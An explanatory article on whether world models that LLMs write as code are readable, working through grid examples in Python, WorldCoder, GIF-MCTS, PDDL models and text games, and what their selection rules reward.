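# Readability of World Models Written as Code by Large Language Models

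## What a world model written as code is, and what makes it readable

A world model predicts what an environment will do next, given its present state and an action. The environment can be a board game, a warehouse or a website, and the agent is whatever picks the actions in it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the results of its actions, build world models so that an agent can try out an action before taking it in the environment. Most of these models are neural networks, which can learn from raw video. But according to *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026), these networks need a great deal of data, their errors accumulate over long predictions, and nobody can inspect or edit the knowledge held in their numerical weights.

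Since about 2023, some researchers have instead asked a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, to write the world model as an ordinary computer program, usually in Python. The result is a code world model. The LLM writes and repairs the program, and the program makes the predictions. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) write in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* that their LLM "does not simulate the world, but instead builds a simulation of the world".

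Researchers who build these systems usually describe the programs as interpretable. Tang and colleagues reason that high-level programming languages exist so that people can read them. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) lists interpretability, speed and precision as advantages of code. Both arguments rest on the choice of language, but Python can be very hard to read, so the claim needs checking against actual programs and readers.

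In September 2025 Meta released a language model named CWM (Code World Model). According to *CWM* (2025), it has 32 billion parameters and was trained partly on records of Python programs as they ran. It is a neural network that predicts what code will do, so it is not a code world model in the sense used here.

### A key, a door and twenty lines of Python

The core of a world model is its transition function, s′ = f(s, a), which takes a state s and an action a and returns the next state s′. Writing it this way assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that the agent can see the whole state. Dainese and colleagues make both assumptions, and both hold in the program below, which describes a small grid where a locked door blocks the way and a key lies on the floor.

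```python
def transition(state, action):
    next_state = dict(state)
    moves = {"up": (0, -1), "down": (0, 1), "left": (-1, 0), "right": (1, 0)}
    if action not in moves:
        return next_state
    dx, dy = moves[action]
    x, y = state["agent"]
    target = (x + dx, y + dy)
    if target in state["walls"]:
        return next_state
    # A locked door opens only for an agent that holds the key.
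    if target == state["door"] and state["locked"]:
        if not state["has_key"]:
            return next_state
        next_state["locked"] = False
    next_state["agent"] = target
    if target == state["key"]:
        next_state["has_key"] = True
        next_state["key"] = None
    return next_state
```

The state is a record with named entries. `agent`, `key` and `door` hold positions as pairs (x, y), `walls` holds the set of blocked cells, and `locked` and `has_key` are true or false. The function copies the record, works out which cell the agent would enter, and changes the copy only if nothing blocks the move.

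In a corridor of four cells in a row, surrounded by walls, the key is at (1, 1), the agent is at (2, 1), the locked door is at (3, 1), and the goal is the empty cell at (4, 1). If the agent moves right before getting the key, `target` becomes (3, 1), the door's cell. Since `locked` is true and `has_key` is false, the door blocks the agent and the function returns the copy unchanged.

Now suppose the agent has fetched the key and returned to (2, 1), so `has_key` is true and `key` is empty, and the action is "right". The entry for "right" in `moves` is (1, 0), so `dx` is 1, `dy` is 0, and the target is (3, 1). That cell is not in `walls`, but it is the door's cell and `locked` is true, so the function enters the door branch. Because `has_key` is true, the function skips the early return, sets `locked` to false in the copy, and then moves the agent to (3, 1). No key remains on the floor, so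 the last branch does nothing, and the function returns a state in which the agent stands in the open doorway.

A planner is a search procedure that tries action sequences inside the world model and picks one. In this corridor it can try all 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 sequences of four moves before the agent takes a step. Exactly one of them ends on the goal: left, right, right, right. The function does not contain the goal, which the planner receives separately, so the same twenty lines work for any other destination in the corridor.

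### Why an agent would plan in a program

Instead of using a program, the agent could ask a language model at every step what would happen next. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, describes both options and notes that the program will run much faster. A planner that tries every sequence of ten moves in the door world needs about 1.4 million predictions. If a language model took one second for each, the search would last sixteen days, while an ordinary computer can run the Python function that many times in a few seconds. Real planners need far fewer predictions, for instance because they remember states they have already visited, but the program remains faster by the same ratio. Dainese and colleagues report that their programs are four to six orders of magnitude faster than querying an LLM as the world model.

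Tang and colleagues spent about 400,000 tokens (the word fragments that providers bill for), or roughly $15, to obtain a model of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agent could then act indefinitely without querying the LLM again, whereas consulting the LLM before each move adds a charge every time.

Prediction errors also accumulate over long sequences. If each prediction is wrong with probability ε, a chain of t predictions is error-free with probability about (1 − ε)^t, which is 36 percent for twenty steps at a 5 percent error rate. Schwoebel and colleagues tested this on three small simulated worlds whose true rules they had written themselves. Their synthesized programs matched the truth in all 24 runs of twenty steps, while an LLM that predicted one step at a time completed none of them. The comparison favors code somewhat, because the team ran small models on consumer hardware and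 the programs were written from a plain-language description of the rules. When the team withheld the rules and supplied only recorded transitions, the programs answered 43 percent of the test questions correctly.

Code also suits only some environments. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that work on text, recommends code where the rules are fixed and a programmer could write them down, as in games or software interfaces. It recommends language models for everyday common sense and the long tail of web pages. Dainese and colleagues (2024) found a similar boundary. GPT-4 Turbo wrote programs that were 91 percent accurate on environments with discrete actions, such as "left" and "right", but 40 percent accurate on environments with continuous actions, many of them simulated physics.

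Accuracy figures like these come from a replay check, which runs the world model on recorded actions and compares its predictions with what the agent observed. For the door program, each record consists of a state, an action and the state that followed, and the program passes if `transition` returns the right state every time. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) studies agents on the unfamiliar puzzle games of the benchmark ARC-AGI-3. It points out that when the agent sees only a screen, the program must also reconstruct the hidden starting state and draw the screen to allow an exact comparison.

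A replay check covers only what the agent has happened to do. Without the comment and the four lines of the door branch, the program would still pass on any recording in which the agent never walked into the locked door. An early program in the WorldCoder experiments did let the agent move through a locked door, and the error surfaced only when the agent tried it. In the experiments of Schwoebel and colleagues without written rules, the largest model's programs reproduced about 90 percent of the recorded transitions but answered only a third of the separate test questions, which were designed to exercise the rarely used branches.

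Rare branches matter a lot for planning. Dainese and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo model a simplified version of *Read to Fight Monsters*, a grid game in which the agent must match items to monsters. They scored planning on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is planning with the true game. A program with 71 percent accuracy scored 0.31, and only a perfect program reached 1. Across their benchmark, they attribute the gap between prediction accuracy and planning performance largely to wrong predictions about how an episode ends, since the recordings contain few endings. Readability is useful in practice because a person can inspect the branch for endings, or for locked doors, even if no recording ever reached it, but this helps only if the person notices the error.

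### Easy to follow, and understood

Readability is how easily a person makes sense of the program text. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2025) quotes a standard definition by the software researchers Buse and Weimer, "a human judgment of how easy a text is to understand". Understanding is the reader's ability, after reading, to predict outputs, find errors and make correct changes. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) makes much the same distinction between how developers rate code and how they perform on tasks about it.

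To test the readability of the door program, we could ask readers to rate how easy the function is to follow on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings would be opinions, so they couldn't be wrong. To test understanding, we could ask whether the agent could ever pick up the key if it lay in the same cell as the locked door. The correct answer is no, because without the key the function returns at the door branch, before the agent moves, and the lines that give the agent the key come after the move. A reader may well rate the program a 5 and still get this wrong, because the answer depends on the order of the branches, which the wording doesn't highlight.

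Removing the door branch makes the program shorter and, if anything, easier to read, but it also makes the program a worse model of the game. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, defines comprehension as a person's "degree of accomplishment in inferring the meaning of source code", and warns that it does not necessarily correlate with readability.

Wyrich separates three things a reader may infer: what the code does, what it should do, and what its author intended. A world model's code should do whatever the environment does, so judging whether it is right takes knowledge of the environment as well as the program. Someone who has never played the game can understand every line of the door program and still not know whether the real key breaks in the lock.

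### What an overseer would do with it

People who work on AI safety care about readability because a readable world model would let an overseer, the person responsible for an agent, inspect what the agent expects to happen before it acts. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a Python codebase whose functions encode the agent's current hypothesis about the environment. If a robot's world model had no rule for locked doors, an overseer could notice the gap by reading the code and stop the robot before it hit a locked door.

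The most developed proposal of this kind is guaranteed safe AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose giving AI systems three parts: a world model, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a numerical bound showing that the system meets the specification. The proof holds only relative to the world model. In one of their examples, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that is provably safe inside the model is safe in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error of 1 percent per step and a hundred steps, that lower bound is about 37 percent. People therefore need to be able to trust the model, so Dalrymple and colleagues say it should ideally be interpretable and understandable, with its relevant aspects "auditable or monitorable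 at run time".

They rank ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would provide. A black-box simulator, one whose inner workings nobody can read, is at Level 1. Level 3 requires probabilistic causal models, which assign probabilities to outcomes and represent what causes what, and these must be "fully audited by human domain experts". Programs written by a language model could land at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. A full audit means finding missing rules as well as following the rules on the page, so it isn't enough for the auditor to find the code easy to follow. The auditor also has to be an expert on the domain, for the reason Wyrich's distinction suggests.

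A more recent position paper, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), asks for world models that are "formally analyzable" as well as predictive, so that an agent can reason about its model and verify it while it learns. Software would then do more of the checking, but it can test only the properties people have written down. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own system, which counts a program as verified if it runs without breaking the declared consistency rules. With one weak language model, this check accepted every program, although none had all its branches right.

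### What a short example leaves open

Nearly anyone can read twenty lines of code about a key and a door, but code world models grow longer than that. When a replay check finds a wrong prediction, the language model writes a patch to remove the error. A good patch states a general rule, while a poor one adds a special case, a branch that covers particular observed situations, such as "if the agent is at (2, 1) and goes right, put it at (3, 1)". Both pass the same check. Do the programs stay readable as patches accumulate, or does an overseer end up with thousands of lines of Python as opaque as the neural networks they were meant to replace?

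It is also unclear what makes the short program readable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that LLM-written models may be interpretable by default, provided the LLM learned from code written by human programmers. On that account, the program is readable at least partly because the LLM inherited a human style. In the door program, the names `has_key` and `locked` convey much of the meaning, the comment states the rule outright, and readers already know how keys and doors work. Renaming `door` to `c`, `locked` to `d` and `has_key` to `e`, and dropping the comment, would not change what the program does, but the door branch would begin `if target == state["c"] and state["d"]:`. How much a reader still understood would indicate how much of the original readability came from the program's structure.

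## What the learning algorithms reward

A system that learns a code world model has an LLM write many programs and keeps one. The published selection rules for the three systems described here don't include readability. The systems choose a program based on whether it runs and whether its predictions match recorded transitions, and one also checks whether the agent's goal is reachable inside it.

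### WorldCoder's two constraints

WorldCoder, the agent that Tang and colleagues built, receives each state as a list of objects. Every object has a name and a position, and some have further fields, such as a door's color and whether it is locked. The LLM reads entries like `Door(2, 2, color=yellow, state=locked)` before it writes any code.

The agent begins with a few random actions and stores each one in a replay buffer, its record of all past steps. Each entry holds the state, the action, the next state, the reward, the goal of the episode, and whether the episode ended. The LLM receives seven randomly chosen entries, each with a short English note on what changed, and writes a transition function. It writes a reward function in the same way, which returns the reward and whether the agent has reached its goal.

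These two functions must exactly reproduce the next state, reward and end signal of every entry in the buffer. They must also make the goal reachable, meaning that at least one sequence of actions from the starting state ends, inside the model, with the goal achieved and a positive reward. Tang and colleagues call this second constraint "optimism under uncertainty".

The goal constraint rules out programs that fit the data perfectly but are useless for planning. In one run, the agent had to pick up a box behind a locked door, and its random actions had only turned it left and right. A program that modeled only turning fitted this data but gave the planner no way to reach the box. To make the goal reachable, the LLM guessed how moving forward works, and later guessed that the agent picks up a key by standing on it. When the agent tried this, the key blocked its path, and the failure was added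 to the data. The LLM then guessed correctly that the agent can pick up the object in front of it. A program built this way mixes rules that the agent has observed with rules that the LLM has invented, and a reader can't reliably tell from the code which are which.

When a program gets an entry wrong, the LLM receives the program, a few entries it predicts correctly, and one it gets wrong, along with the wrong prediction or the error message. The prompt asks why the code and the environment differ and requests a new version. It ends: "If the code is too long, try to refactor it to be shorter." This is the closest the repair loop comes to asking for readable code, and ignoring the request costs a program nothing. (Some later experiments tell the agent much more firmly to simplify.)

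### Choosing the next program to repair

Each repair produces a new program, and WorldCoder keeps the old one too, so it needs a way to decide which program to repair next. It treats the choice like a row of slot machines with unknown odds. For each program it keeps a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, over the chance that a repair will produce a program that satisfies the constraints. The distribution starts with the parameters

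α = 1 + C·h and β = 1 + C·(1 − h), with C = 5,

where h is the share of the replay buffer that the program explains. The mean is α / (α + β).

WorldCoder's search tends to move away from programs that the LLM repeatedly fails to repair. It draws one random number from each program's Beta distribution and repairs the program with the highest draw, a method called Thompson sampling. A program that explains 60 percent of the buffer has h = 0.6, so it starts at Beta(4, 3), with a mean of 4/7, or about 0.57. Each failed repair adds one to β, so after one failure the program is at Beta(4, 4), with a mean of 0.50, the same as an untried program that explains half the data. A program that explains 90 percent starts with a mean of 0.79, but three failed repairs lower it to 0.55, below that of the untried 60 percent program.

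WorldCoder runs this search first for data fit alone and then for both constraints, and it stops after 50 repairs if none has succeeded. The only property of a program that enters the formula is h, so two programs that explain the same share of the data get the same prior, even if one is twenty clear lines and the other is two hundred lines of nested exceptions.

In Sokoban, WorldCoder built its model from its first 50 actions and could then solve levels with more boxes, though levels with five or more were too hard for its planner. ReAct, a method in which the LLM reasons before each move, solved about 15 percent of the basic levels. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. Tang and colleagues point out that Sokoban dates from 1982, so GPT-4 almost surely knew the game already.

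WorldCoder also played five games in sequence from Minigrid, a set of small grid games with keys, doors and balls, reusing what it had learned. When it had to start each game from scratch, only the version with the goal constraint solved the harder ones. In the game with a box behind a locked door, that version needed at most 100 actions, while PPO, a standard neural method, still failed after 300 million.

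The final program for that game has flaws that the score didn't penalize. Its `pickup_item` function still searches the agent's own cell for items, a leftover from the wrong guess about standing on the key. Before searching the cell ahead, it calls `check_no_obstacle_between`, which, according to a comment, makes sure no wall or door is in the way. But that function repeats its check min(|dx|, |dy|) times, and one of those distances is always zero for the cell directly ahead, so it checks nothing and always returns true. Another function, `toggle_door`, crashes if the agent faces a door with empty hands, because it looks up the color of an item the agent isn't carrying. Leftover code and empty checks lower h only if they change a prediction, and a crash lowers it only once the buffer contains a step that triggers it.

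### GIF-MCTS and its benchmark

Dainese and colleagues give the LLM a written description of the environment and recordings. For most environments, five recordings show random play and five show mediocre play. The LLM writes a Python class whose `step` function returns the next state, the reward and an end signal.

GIF-MCTS, short for "generate, improve and fix" with Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of programs, spending most of its effort on branches that have scored well and some on neglected ones. The generate action keeps the opening lines of a program and has the LLM write the rest. The improve action shows the LLM a whole program with one wrong prediction and the correct answer, and asks it to explain the error and rewrite the code. If a program crashes, the fix action sends it back to the LLM with the error message, up to three times.

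The score that guides the search is the program's accuracy over N recorded transitions:

A = (1/N) · Σ (⅓·[next state correct] + ⅓·[reward correct] + ⅓·[end signal correct])

Each bracket is 1 if the prediction matches the recording and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a recording has 100 transitions and the episode ends on the last one. A program that never ends an episode but gets everything else right loses a third of a point out of 100, so its accuracy is 99.7 percent. The wrong endings mentioned earlier therefore hurt planning far more than they lower accuracy.

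The benchmark contains 18 environments from Gymnasium, a standard reinforcement learning library, with tasks ranging from balancing a pole to controlling a simulated humanoid. Dainese and colleagues compared GIF-MCTS with their own reimplementation of WorldCoder. As before, a planning score of 1 in the table means performance equal to planning with the true environment.

| LLM and number of calls | Method | Accuracy, discrete actions | Planning score, discrete actions | Accuracy, continuous actions | Planning score, continuous actions |
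|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 50 calls | GIF-MCTS | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 70B, 50 calls | WorldCoder | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 10 calls | GIF-MCTS | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 10 calls | WorldCoder | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

GIF-MCTS had the best result in every column, though several of the gaps are within the reported error. Dainese and colleagues credit the variety of programs it tries. They also counted the actions that led to the best program in each search. With Llama 3 on the environments with discrete actions, improvements made up 45 percent of all actions but only 17.5 percent of those on the path to the best program. With GPT-4 Turbo, there were no improvements on that path. Most of the winning programs in these environments were therefore newly written with few patches, which probably makes them easier to read, but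 the search selected them only for their higher scores.

Dainese and colleagues write that generated code is untrusted and that a human expert should always check it before use, but their search does not measure how hard the code is to check.

### Rules in, game engine out

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes et al., 2025) extended the approach to two-player games, including games with dice and hidden cards. The LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received a game's rules in plain language and five recorded games, and had to write the functions that OpenSpiel, a library of games, requires. These functions update the state, list the legal moves, determine what each player can see, give the odds of chance events, assign rewards and detect the end of the game. For games with hidden information, the LLM also wrote an inference function that guesses the hidden state from what a player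 has seen.

Software turned every recorded transition into unit tests, which are automatic pass-or-fail checks. When a test failed, the error message went back to the LLM, and the system used the same Thompson sampling as WorldCoder to pick the next program to repair. The process ended when every test passed or the budget ran out.

Lehrach and colleagues then tested each program on 10,000 transitions from 100 other playthroughs. The programs for the five games without hidden information were correct, and a planner using them played about as well as one using the true game code. For four of the five games with hidden information, the programs passed every training test and got at least 98 percent of the held-out transitions right. The exception was gin rummy, whose program was still wrong on roughly a fifth to a quarter of the held-out transitions after 500 LLM calls. Lehrach and colleagues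 blame the game's multi-stage scoring. The planner matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves in nine of the ten games.

### A lookup table would score just as well

Consider the corridor with the locked door again, and let the state be just the agent's position, whether it has the key, and whether the door is locked. The agent walks into the locked door, fetches the key, comes back, opens the door and steps through to the goal. The following program reproduces all five moves:

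```python
recorded = {
    ((2, 1), False, True, "right"): ((2, 1), False, True),
    ((2, 1), False, True, "left"):  ((1, 1), True,  True),
    ((1, 1), True,  True, "right"): ((2, 1), True,  True),
    ((2, 1), True,  True, "right"): ((3, 1), True,  False),
    ((3, 1), True,  False, "right"): ((4, 1), True,  False),
}

def transition(state, action):
    return recorded.get((*state, action), state)
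```

The program looks up the state and action in a table, and if it finds no entry, it returns the state unchanged. It contains no rule about doors or keys. If the agent walks back from the goal, the program predicts that the agent will stay where it is. The program predicts all five recorded moves correctly, but it is wrong on 6 of the 28 combinations of the corridor's 7 reachable states and 4 actions.

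With columns for reward and end signal, such a table would get h = 1 in WorldCoder and A = 1 in GIF-MCTS. If it also stored the other OpenSpiel outputs, it would pass all of Lehrach and colleagues' unit tests. It could also satisfy WorldCoder's goal constraint with one invented entry that leads to the goal, until the agent tried that move. A table for thousands of steps would run to thousands of lines, and nobody could learn the game from it. The published programs run from under 100 lines to over 4,000, and none of these scores would be higher for the shorter of two equally accurate programs.

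Dainese and colleagues noticed the problem when testing GIF-MCTS on APPS, a collection of programming puzzles. The LLM could memorize the answers to the tests and return them, so they showed it examples from only half of the tests and scored it on all of them. For world models, however, they computed accuracy over the training recordings.

These scores don't rule out tables, so the readable text must come from somewhere else, partly from the prompt. WorldCoder's Minigrid prompts include a template with classes such as `Agent`, `Key`, `Door` and `Wall`, plus two helper functions that find objects by name or position. All of these classes and functions reappear in the final program.

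Some of the readability comes from a fixed interface. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), a follow-up on game models, requires every program to define `apply_action`, `get_legal_actions`, `get_current_player`, `get_rewards` and `get_observations`. Anyone who has read one of these programs knows where to find the legal moves in the next one. But the interface fixes only the functions' names and purposes, so the body of `get_legal_actions` could still be a lookup table.

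The rest of the code's readability comes from how the LLM tends to write. WorldCoder's printed prompts contain no request for comments, but the transition function it produced for Sokoban has nine. Dainese and colleagues found that parts of their generated environments resembled implementations available online, including the values of physical constants. This fits Dalrymple and colleagues' suggestion that LLMs pick up a human style, and human programmers rarely model a game as a table of every move.

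### Do general rules win anyway?

One argument is that learning algorithms reward readable programs indirectly. A general rule such as "a locked door opens only with a key" is easier to read than a list of cases, and it also predicts situations that no recording contains. If this holds generally, any test on new data would favor readable code.

The held-out results support part of this. A table built from five games would do badly on 10,000 transitions from a hundred other games, so the programs that scored 98 percent or more must contain general rules. WorldCoder also runs a version of this test automatically, because its agent keeps acting and every new step can expose a wrong prediction.

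Tang and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment with |S| states, their agent finds the correct model within |S| × (K + 1) actions. K is the size of the largest set of observations in which none follows from the others, given the candidate programs. If the candidates include every possible table, no observation follows from the others, so in the corridor K is 28 and the limit is 7 × 29 = 203 actions. If every candidate has the same general rule for movement, one observed step determines the results of many others, so K and the limit are smaller.

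None of this changes which program the search prefers at a given moment. Suppose the agent has taken 51 steps and a table covers the first 50. The table explains 50 of the 51 steps, so its starting mean in WorldCoder's formula is 0.84, compared with 0.57 for a general program that explains 60 percent. The simplest repair is to add one more entry to the table. Lehrach and colleagues likewise used their held-out transitions to report accuracy after the search had finished, not to choose programs. When they hid the opponent's cards during training as well, the inference function for a bargaining game passed all its training tests but got only 67 percent of the held-out cases right.

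The general rules may also come from the rules text rather than the data. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, had LLMs write models of three small games with and without the written rules. With the rules, every program that matched all its recordings also matched the game almost everywhere a planner went. For tic-tac-toe, a check of all 16,167 possible transitions found no errors that could affect planning. Without the rules, none of the five attempts at each of the two unfamiliar games produced a program that matched its recordings. Two of five attempts succeeded for an enlarged tic-tac-toe, which Aguilar Martín attributes to recall. In these experiments, the LLM mostly translated rules that a person had written in general form.

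Even a search that did choose by held-out accuracy would reward only part of what makes code readable. It would weed out tables and many special cases in favor of general rules, but it wouldn't favor clear names, accurate comments or a sensible layout, because these don't affect predictions. As with the door program, code with single-letter names, no comments and the whole function crammed into one expression would score just as well. The misleading function `check_no_obstacle_between` would pass too.

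### A perfect score and a lost game

In July 2026 Aguilar Martín reported programs that passed their replay check perfectly but still lost games because they lacked one rule. The game was a small chess variant invented by Lehrach and colleagues, in which each side tries to capture the other's general on a 5 × 5 board. If both generals are alive after 100 moves, the game is normally a draw, but Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak that gives the win to the side with more pieces. The tiebreak decided only 2.5 percent of games between players who moved at random, but about half of the games between competent planners, who often played until the move limit.

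The first experiment used a hand-written program that was correct except that it lacked the tiebreak. A planner using it won 40.4 percent of 2,400 games against a planner that knew the full rules, with draws counted as half a win. When both planners knew the full rules, the figure was 49.5 percent. A program without the tiebreak could match the true game on at least 98 percent of the states its planner visited.

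The second experiment used programs that an LLM wrote from rules that omitted the tiebreak. Nine of 20 programs matched their recordings perfectly, and planners using those nine won 34.5 percent of their games. When the LLM received the complete rules, all 20 programs matched perfectly, and their planners won 47.1 percent.

The replay check missed the tiebreak rule because its recordings came from random play. If a rule decides a share r of random games, the chance that it decides none of N games is (1 − r)^N. With r = 0.0253 and the 40 or so games in each recording, that is about 36 percent. With 200 games it would be 0.6 percent. In ten of the 20 runs, the recording did include a game decided by the tiebreak, but none of those programs reached a perfect score within five rounds of repair. Adding a few special cases would have been enough to pass, but the LLM kept writing a program for the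 rules it had received.

Aguilar Martín designed this game to produce the failure, so the result shows that the failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. Six other rules didn't work as test cases because every rule with a strong effect on play also came up in at least 12 percent of random games, often enough for a check to catch it. A better check may also take little computation. In another purpose-built game, one with hidden information, 2,000 random games failed to expose a wrong inference function, but replacing one of them with a game played by a competent planner exposed it.

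The program has no tiebreak and returns a draw at the hundredth move, as the rules given to the LLM require. A reader who had only those rules would approve the code, though a curious one might wonder whether five pieces against one should be a draw and ask someone who plays the game. A reader who knew about the tiebreak could find the error in a single branch, if the code was clear enough to lead them there. These are inferences from the rules, because Aguilar Martín measured games won and lost, not what readers notice. The crash in WorldCoder's `toggle_door` is a different kind of error, because anyone who traces that function with an empty-handed agent can find it without having seen the game.

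## The published programs, from under 100 lines to over 4,000

The selection rules don't reward readability, so the evidence for it has to come from the programs themselves. Several teams print code from their experiments in an appendix, and some put complete models online. These listings show how readable individual programs are, but not how common readable programs are.

Dainese and colleagues call code in general interpretable. Tang and colleagues also call a specific program, their model of Sokoban, "human-understandable" and print it so that others can judge. The best support for these claims comes from a set of models written in 2023, because people read those models and corrected them error by error.

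### Fifty-nine errors in forty-one actions

Some of the earliest world models by LLMs were in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which planning researchers have used since the late 1990s to describe what actions do. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can act, and an effect, which lists what the action changes. A rule for the locked door could look like this:

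```
(:action unlock-door
  :parameters (?d - door ?k - key)
  :precondition (and (agent-next-to ?d) (agent-holds ?k) (locked ?d))
  :effect (not (locked ?d)))
```

Here `?d` stands for any door and `?k` for any key. A true-or-false fact such as `(locked ?d)` is a predicate. Like a world model in Python, the PDDL model gives the next state for a state and an action. A standard planner can search it. The language allows little besides preconditions and effects, so every action has the same layout no matter who wrote it.

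In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write 41 such actions: 22 for a household robot with one arm, 13 for a tire-changing problem called Tyreworld, and 6 for a delivery problem called Logistics. GPT-4 wrote one action at a time from English descriptions, adding new predicates to a shared list as needed. It then went through all the actions again with the full list, because a predicate invented for one action can reveal a missing condition in another.

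GPT-4 also had to write an English description of every new predicate. Guan and colleagues call this "crucial for enabling any user to easily understand and inspect" the models. Their intended user never has to read PDDL, because the LLM first translates each action into English. Their claim of readability therefore applies more to the translation than to the code.

Graduate students who knew PDDL marked and corrected every error they found in the models. They found 59 in GPT-4's models: 53 in the household actions, 2 in Logistics and 4 in Tyreworld. Three were syntax errors, and the other 56 were factual, such as a missing precondition or effect. The corrected models contain 433 parameters and conditions, so there was about one error for every seven. GPT-3.5-Turbo's models had more than 350 errors, and in two of the three domains they were too messy for an exact count.

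GPT-4's action for mashing food in a blender listed both "the food is in the blender" and "the food is not in the blender" as effects. A reader can catch that contradiction from the text alone. Its action for picking up an object from a piece of furniture ignored anything stacked on top of the object. Nothing in that text looks wrong, so a reader has to think of stacked objects to notice the error. Similarly, a reader can find the crash in WorldCoder's `toggle_door` from the code alone, but has to think of ties to notice the missing tiebreak in the chess variant.

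The person sent the corrections to GPT-4 in ordinary sentences, for example that the food can no longer be picked up once the robot has mashed it. Fixing the 56 factual errors took 59 messages, because the person had to repeat one complaint and GPT-4 twice introduced a new error during a repair. Software that checks PDDL syntax handled the remaining three errors.

With the corrected models, the planner Fast Downward found valid plans for 95 percent of 27 household tasks and all 21 Logistics tasks. GPT-4, planning without the models, solved 15 percent of the household tasks and none of the Logistics tasks. Guan and colleagues trace the remaining failures to mistranslated goals, so the annotators probably caught every error that mattered for these 48 tasks, though the models may contain others that would only show up in different tasks.

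This is rare evidence that people read a world model by an LLM, found its errors and got them fixed. But the readers were specialists and the language was very restrictive. The experiment doesn't show whether someone who doesn't know PDDL could find the same errors from the English versions. Guan and colleagues argue that checking actions takes no more mental effort than checking plans, because anyone who checks a plan must keep the rules in mind. That seems plausible to me for a model this small, with only forty-one short actions.

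### Text games of several hundred lines

In *ByteSized32*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2023) moved the same idea into Python. They set out to have GPT-4 write "explicit, interpretable, and interactive world models" as text games, which a player controls by typing commands. Each game simulates an everyday task such as washing dishes or boiling water.

The team first built 32 example games, which average 618 lines, including 198 lines of comments. Each opens with a structured English summary of the task, the important objects, the available actions, the distractions and the solution. The objects form a hierarchy. For example, a dishwasher is both a `Device`, which a player can switch on, and a `Container`, which can hold things. A reader who understands these two classes already knows much of what the dishwasher does.

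GPT-4 then received one example game and a summary of a new one, and wrote the new game in the same style. It produced 96 games, with about three-quarters as much code as the examples. Wang and colleagues report that without an example, GPT-4's games were less challenging and lacked a consistent interface. So at least part of the layout that makes these programs easy to navigate came from people.

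At first, 28 percent of the games ran without errors, and after up to three rounds of repair, 57 percent did. GPT-4 made the repairs from Python's error messages, rewriting the whole program to fix one error at a time. A person then played the games and could win 38 percent of them.

Wang and colleagues argue that the code shows what the LLM has and hasn't understood, and describe it as "a formal and interpretable means to explicitly assess how LLMs understand the world". In one game, the player had to put the soil back into a hole before placing the treasure in it. In another, the player could carry water without a container. Both mistakes are easy to recognize once someone points them out, but it isn't clear what they show about GPT-4, which may have learned that treasure goes in before soil and still written two conditions in the wrong order.

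People did judge these games, but mostly to find out whether GPT-4 could replace them. Two experts checked whether the games contained the required objects, actions and distractions, and GPT-4 answered the same questions from the code. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.96 for objects, 0.75 for actions and 0.50 for distractions. Agreement on distractions may be lower because they depend on an object's role in the game, while checking for an object such as a sink only requires finding the word in the code.

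No one corrected these games the way annotators corrected the PDDL models. Wang and colleagues estimate that a single game could contain hundreds of large and small errors, which makes even automatic repair expensive.

A later project, *ByteSized32Refactored* (2025), rebuilt the 32 example games on a shared library of general classes called GameBasic. This reduces repetition, so someone who reads several games needs to learn the common parts only once, but reading even one game now requires looking in the library to find out what a container does.

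### WorldCoder's Sokoban program, read closely

The program that Tang and colleagues call human-understandable has a transition function and a reward function. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The transition function has 47 lines, including a short description of its inputs and outputs and the nine comments mentioned earlier. It looks up the direction of the move, finds the cell the player would enter, and makes up to three checks:

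- whether that cell is a wall
- whether it holds a box
- if it does, whether there is a wall or a second box behind that box

Cyclomatic complexity, a common measure of how tangled a function is, counts the independent paths through it, and each simple branch adds one. This function scores only 4.

A reader can learn the movement rules of Sokoban from it in a minute or two. Walls block the player, who can push one box but not two in a row. The player can't pull a box either, although no line states this. The reader can infer it by checking the whole function and seeing that boxes only move in the same direction as the player. This is easy with 47 lines, but confirming that a rule is absent gets harder as the program grows, because the rule could be anywhere.

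The comments help, but one of them is wrong when read alone. According to the comment after the wall check, the player moves to the new position. But the player does not move if a box in that cell is stuck, and this exception appears in a later comment.

The reward function is harder to read. It has about twenty lines and no comments, and its main conditions put one search inside another. The player loses 0.1 points for each move, earns 1 point when a box arrives on a target, and loses 1 point when a box leaves a target. When every box is on a target, the player earns 10 points and the game ends. To work out the rule for arriving boxes, a reader must see that the code looks for a box that is on a target now and checks that no box was on the same target before the move.

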